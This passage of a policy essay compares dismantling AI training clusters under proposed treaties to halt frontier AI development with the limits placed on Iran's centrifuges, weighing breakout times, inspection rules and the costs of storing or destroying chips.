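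If the owner could buy newer chips, the old ones would matter less. Iran's old IR-1 centrifuges likewise lost much of their importance once the country could make better ones. About 40,000 GB200s have the capacity of 100,000 H100s and fit into 550 racks instead of 1,560. At 26 racks a day, technicians would install them in three weeks. Epoch AI assumes a lag of about three months between the sale of chips and their deployment, so even newly ordered chips could be running within months if factories have them to sell.

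### What could make it faster

Practice makes installing chips much faster. Colossus 2 gained its second group of 110,000 chips in the 169 days up to 6 April 2026, then another 220,000 in the next 70 days, almost five times the rate. Some of the improvement must have come from preparation, since xAI had been building cooling arrays through the winter. SpaceX says it has a repeatable procedure for reconfiguring and recommissioning its clusters when it adopts new chips. An owner that used the same procedure to take a cluster apart would know in advance which steps were slow.

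Such an owner could also prepare legally by stocking cables, pumps and power supplies for its ordinary data centres, or by building halls with more power and cooling than their current servers need. Iran did something similar in the winter of 2020–21, when it laid pipework for 18 cascades before it had the machines to fill them. Rehearsing the rebuild would be harder to disguise, but a company that regularly moved ordinary servers between halls would train its crews in much of the work.

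The owner might not need to rebuild one large cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips at separate sites could carry out a large training run together. They expect a government that broke a ban on such runs to do so covertly, by spreading the work widely. Twenty groups of that size would equal the original Colossus. Each would need fewer than 80 racks and about 7 megawatts for its computing equipment, slightly less than the grid was supplying to the Memphis factory when Colossus opened. Slower links between sites would leave more of the chips' capacity unused, so training would take longer than 145 days. But a crew could install 80 racks within a week, and an owner with twenty small halls ready could avoid most of the delay caused by stripping a large one.

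## Dismantlement in proposals to halt frontier AI training

The most detailed proposals for halting frontier AI training would leave most clusters in place and put inspectors inside them. Under the fullest draft treaty, a country would have to give up its clusters only if it left or broke the agreement. The draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a size that some companies had exceeded by 2025. The ban would last until developers knew how to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) safely, which could take decades.

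### Monitored clusters and the limit of 16 chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre, open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.

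Some of the rules resemble those for Iran's centrifuges. Countries would keep a register of their chips and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, so that nobody could report chips as broken and repair them later.

The draft would also ban research into better algorithms, and the limit of 16 is low partly in case some of that research continues anyway. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size in the last section's example, would take a thousand years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. After six years of such progress, the same 16 chips could reach that run's level of ability in less than a year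 and a half.

If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. This resembles the treatment of Fordow's idle cascades. The owner could probably restart the cluster within two weeks. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would then pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours. That would breach the treaty but would not yet be a breakout, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation and was not a superintelligence.

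The draft requires a withdrawing country to give twelve months' notice and, within that time, to hand over its clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say that this goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The requirement would be hardest to enforce where it mattered most, against a government that withdrew to build superintelligence, because that government would want to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues mention tougher options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or placing important clusters in third countries that could seize them.

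*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months' notice. The signatories would need that long to stay ahead of a non-signatory rival that had just bought chips and started building. The paper pessimistically assumes that no country can switch off another's chips and that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is another plan, written as a scenario that recommends what the two governments should do. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), they agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and developers train models only in audited clusters. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this tracking by arguing that neither side would then have to trust the other. Controls built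 into new chips might one day make monitoring less intrusive, but *5 Plan A scenarios* points out that governments may still have to collect existing chips.

### Destroying the chips

Scher and colleagues accept that destroying AI chips would lengthen breakout time, because anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would first have to learn to make chips, which is slow and hard to hide. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if governments also shut down the supply chain.

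They still prefer to keep the chips, because existing AI services are useful and they believe inspectors can check what chips are doing. They therefore don't think a longer breakout time is "clearly worth the cost of shutting off all AI chips". Permission to keep using chips under supervision is also one of the draft's main incentives to join.

The estimate of a decade depends on closing the factories. Gan assumes that a leading country's computing capacity doubles every six months, so the chips it adds in the next six months would match its current capacity. Destroying its whole stock while the factories kept supplying it would set it back by only about six months. Iran's workshops would likewise have limited the value of destroying its stored centrifuges. The draft addresses this problem with an optional cap on annual chip production, meant to stop a country from stocking up before it withdraws.

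Governments could close the chip factories more easily than Iran's workshops. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also makes this comparison in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, an essay on the June 2025 strikes, where he writes that there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML. The advantage may not last, because China already makes some notable AI chips.

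Great powers have agreed to destroy valuable equipment in the past. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the warships each country had to scrap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production plants and have verifiably destroyed most of them. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents for other parts of their draft. But those governments gave up weapons and weapons plants, whereas AI chips also have profitable civilian uses.

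### How long a breakout should take

Negotiators with Iran chose a breakout time of one year, then set limits on centrifuges and uranium to achieve it. In September 2026 one supporter of an AI pause proposed doing the same for AI, with a target of at least two to three years. The breakout period would end when an AI could improve itself without human help, or could help someone carry out a biological attack. The target is long because AI progress is hard to predict. A pause designed to give three years might give only one, which would still leave governments time to act, but a pause designed to give one year might give only four months.

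Governments could reach the target by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. On this view, they should also delete the weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up a model) of the most capable models. The 2015 deal similarly limited Iran's enriched uranium, the starting material for further enrichment, as well as its centrifuges.

Dismantling clusters would provide only a small part of a two- to three-year delay. Removing the racks would delay a long training run by about a month, and stripping the whole hall would delay it by perhaps three to six months. The rest of the delay would have to come from weaker starting models, fewer chips or closed factories.

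It is also unclear what endpoint to use for an AI breakout time. For Iran, analysts knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would take. Brundage thinks some important changes might take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more. One example he gives of something hard to monitor is a company disabling a safety feature because it slows an effort to automate AI research. Dismantling the clusters that trained a model would not prevent this if the company could do it on the chips still running.

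AI might also speed up its own development. Gan models the progress from AI that can automate the programming of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the first half takes about 15 months and the second about three. A halt at the midpoint would therefore leave a breakout time of three months or less. Adding a month to the breakout time would matter much more at that point than at the start, when it is 18 months.

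Gan's main result is about how long two rival countries would keep to a pause. Each has to pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from advancing in secret, and it needs more monitoring if it would have less time to respond. In the example, the country that is behind initially needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both keep adding chips during the pause, so this catch-up time drops below 6.9 months in month 19, when cooperation stops being worth its cost, and reaches 5.7 months after two years. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

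If the country that is behind had its clusters in storage and needed an extra month to rebuild them, then by Gan's figures cooperation would last until about month 23, roughly four months longer. But in this model, a government responds to a secret advance by restarting its own development. If that government's clusters were in storage too, it would also lose a month, and the gain would disappear.

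Dismantling clusters on both sides therefore allows more time only for responses that don't need a cluster, such as sanctions, sabotage or air strikes. This limit did not apply to the Iran deal, because the six powers had not put any of their own equipment in storage. Capping chip production might do more to sustain an agreement, since growth in the number of chips during the pause shortens the time to respond.

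Brundage doubts that inspection can settle such a crisis, because inspectors can establish what a country has done but other governments still have to decide how to respond. He writes that hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet bombs were falling anyway. He doesn't dismiss limits or longer breakout times, since he thinks the 2015 deal might have prevented that war if it had survived.

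### Where centrifuges and AI chips differ

AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they produce trained models as centrifuges produce enriched uranium. The comparison fits the machines well, but a trained model is a poor match for enriched uranium. Supporters of chip monitoring often compare chips with uranium instead. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, that analogy rests on the idea that each technology depends on a single scarce resource, so tracking that resource deals with most of the risk.

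Inspectors can count both centrifuges and AI chips, at least at large sites. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so an inventory there would start with many chips unaccounted for, as an inventory of centrifuges in Iran would today.

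For now, a small hidden stock of chips is less dangerous than a small hidden stock of Iran's centrifuges. With a single hidden cascade, Iran could enrich enough of its 60 percent uranium for a bomb in about three weeks. A thousand hidden H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but they would need 16 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms would shorten that time, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

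Technical staff would keep their skills during a halt about as well as they did in Iran. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose that inspectors interview researchers and track where they work, and cite as a precedent a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. But the draft would let engineers go on running large clusters for permitted uses, so they would stay in practice, as Iran's crews did.

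The biggest difference is that nobody can reliably take back a trained model. Inspectors could weigh the enriched uranium that Iran shipped to Russia, and Iran no longer had it, but a company that deletes a model's weights might have another copy on a few drives. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Deleting the best private models would set a violator back only as far as the best published one, which the supporter of the three-year target estimates is six to eight months behind. The draft therefore limits further training of these older models to 10^23 FLOP, much as a deal might let Iran keep partly enriched uranium but forbid it to enrich the material much further.

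Algorithms are even harder to take back, because people carry them in their heads. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that knowledge can't be uninvented once it has spread, and concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it. It gives an example from June 2026, when the US government made the AI company Anthropic suspend its most capable models over a vulnerability. Anthropic noted that rival systems could already reproduce it.

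This is a good argument against relying on deletion, but a weaker one against limiting hardware. Iran's engineers also kept their knowledge, but they still needed centrifuges to use it. As long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, even someone who knows how to do it needs a cluster.

Stored chips might lose their value faster than stored centrifuges did. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But their draft would also ban research into faster or more efficient chips. If the ban worked, stored chips would still be among the best available when a country decided to break the agreement, which would make them a greater concern than under a treaty that let chips improve.

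The parties would also be far more powerful than Iran. The draft would let any member use force as a last resort against a country trying to build superintelligence, and it cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. But the United States and China seem unlikely to bomb each other's data centres, even if the treaty allowed it. The extra weeks might therefore be less useful than they were with Iran, because military action, one of the main things a government could do in that time, would be so dangerous.

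### Whether to take the racks out

The case for dismantlement is strongest for chips that would be switched off anyway, as the draft already requires wherever inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing. Removing the racks that hold these chips would lose no computing during the halt. It would raise the time needed to restart training from days to about three weeks, and cameras or inspectors in the hall would see the racks being brought back.

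Those weeks could matter because the draft's procedures take time. A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. If the matter went further, inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block such an inspection on its own territory. Inspectors already stationed at a declared cluster would not need this permission, but their governments would still have to check the inspectors' report and agree on a response. An owner who restarted a switched-off cluster might be training before the governments had finished.

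Removing the racks would make the most difference if a dangerous training run were short, and nobody knows whether it would be. On the last section's assumptions, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 26 to 145 days, depending on the chips, so governments would have weeks to respond even if the racks had stayed in place.

Another objection is that racks are easier to steal from a warehouse than from a working data centre. Stored chips use no power and give off no heat, so inspectors could confirm they were still there only through seals, cameras and visits. Iran ended such monitoring at Hall B and, according to Ford (2025), barred some inspectors from the country.

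Keeping the machines in a hall that inspectors can visit doesn't guarantee other governments enough time to respond either. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors still had regular access in Iran just before the 2025 strikes, but the country could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks.

Gathering working chips in a few places has another advantage over putting them in storage. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, another version of the institute's treaty, notes that consolidating them would make them easier for other countries to destroy if one party kept violating the agreement. Racks scattered among warehouses would be harder to destroy. Storing them at the original site would avoid that problem but make them quicker to reinstall.

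The case for dismantling chips is weaker when they could still do permitted work. At the draft's 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and a halt of several years could use up most of their working lives. The owner would lose all that computing so that a breach might take a month longer. Scher and colleagues are reluctant to shut down all AI chips, which seems right here if inspectors can distinguish permitted work from training. The researchers admit that this may become harder as AI improves.

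| What happens to the hardware | Useful work during the halt | Delay if the owner breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep running under inspection | Existing models | None |
| Chips switched off in place | None | Days to two weeks |
| Fast network removed | Existing models, perhaps more slowly | Probably weeks; longer if the parts are abroad |
| Racks removed | None | About three weeks to the first training, two months to full capacity |
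| Hall stripped | None | Four to seven months to full capacity |
| A country's chips destroyed, factories still supplying it | None from the old chips | About six months, if capacity had been doubling that fast |
| Chips destroyed and supply chain closed | None | A decade or more, by Scher and colleagues' estimate |

Removing only the fast network would cost much less than removing the racks. With 2025 methods, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model. Scher and colleagues point out that chips joined by slow cables could therefore run models for customers but not train large ones. Their draft would let inspectors impose such limits. To undo them, an owner would have to reinstall the switches and recable the racks, and that work would be hard to hide from anyone in the hall.

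Iran quickly restored the links it had removed between Fordow's cascades, so it would be safer to send an AI cluster's network switches abroad than to store them on site. Negotiators would also have to watch for new methods of training over slow connections, which could allow training to continue without the removed network. The draft would restrict research into these methods for much the same reason.
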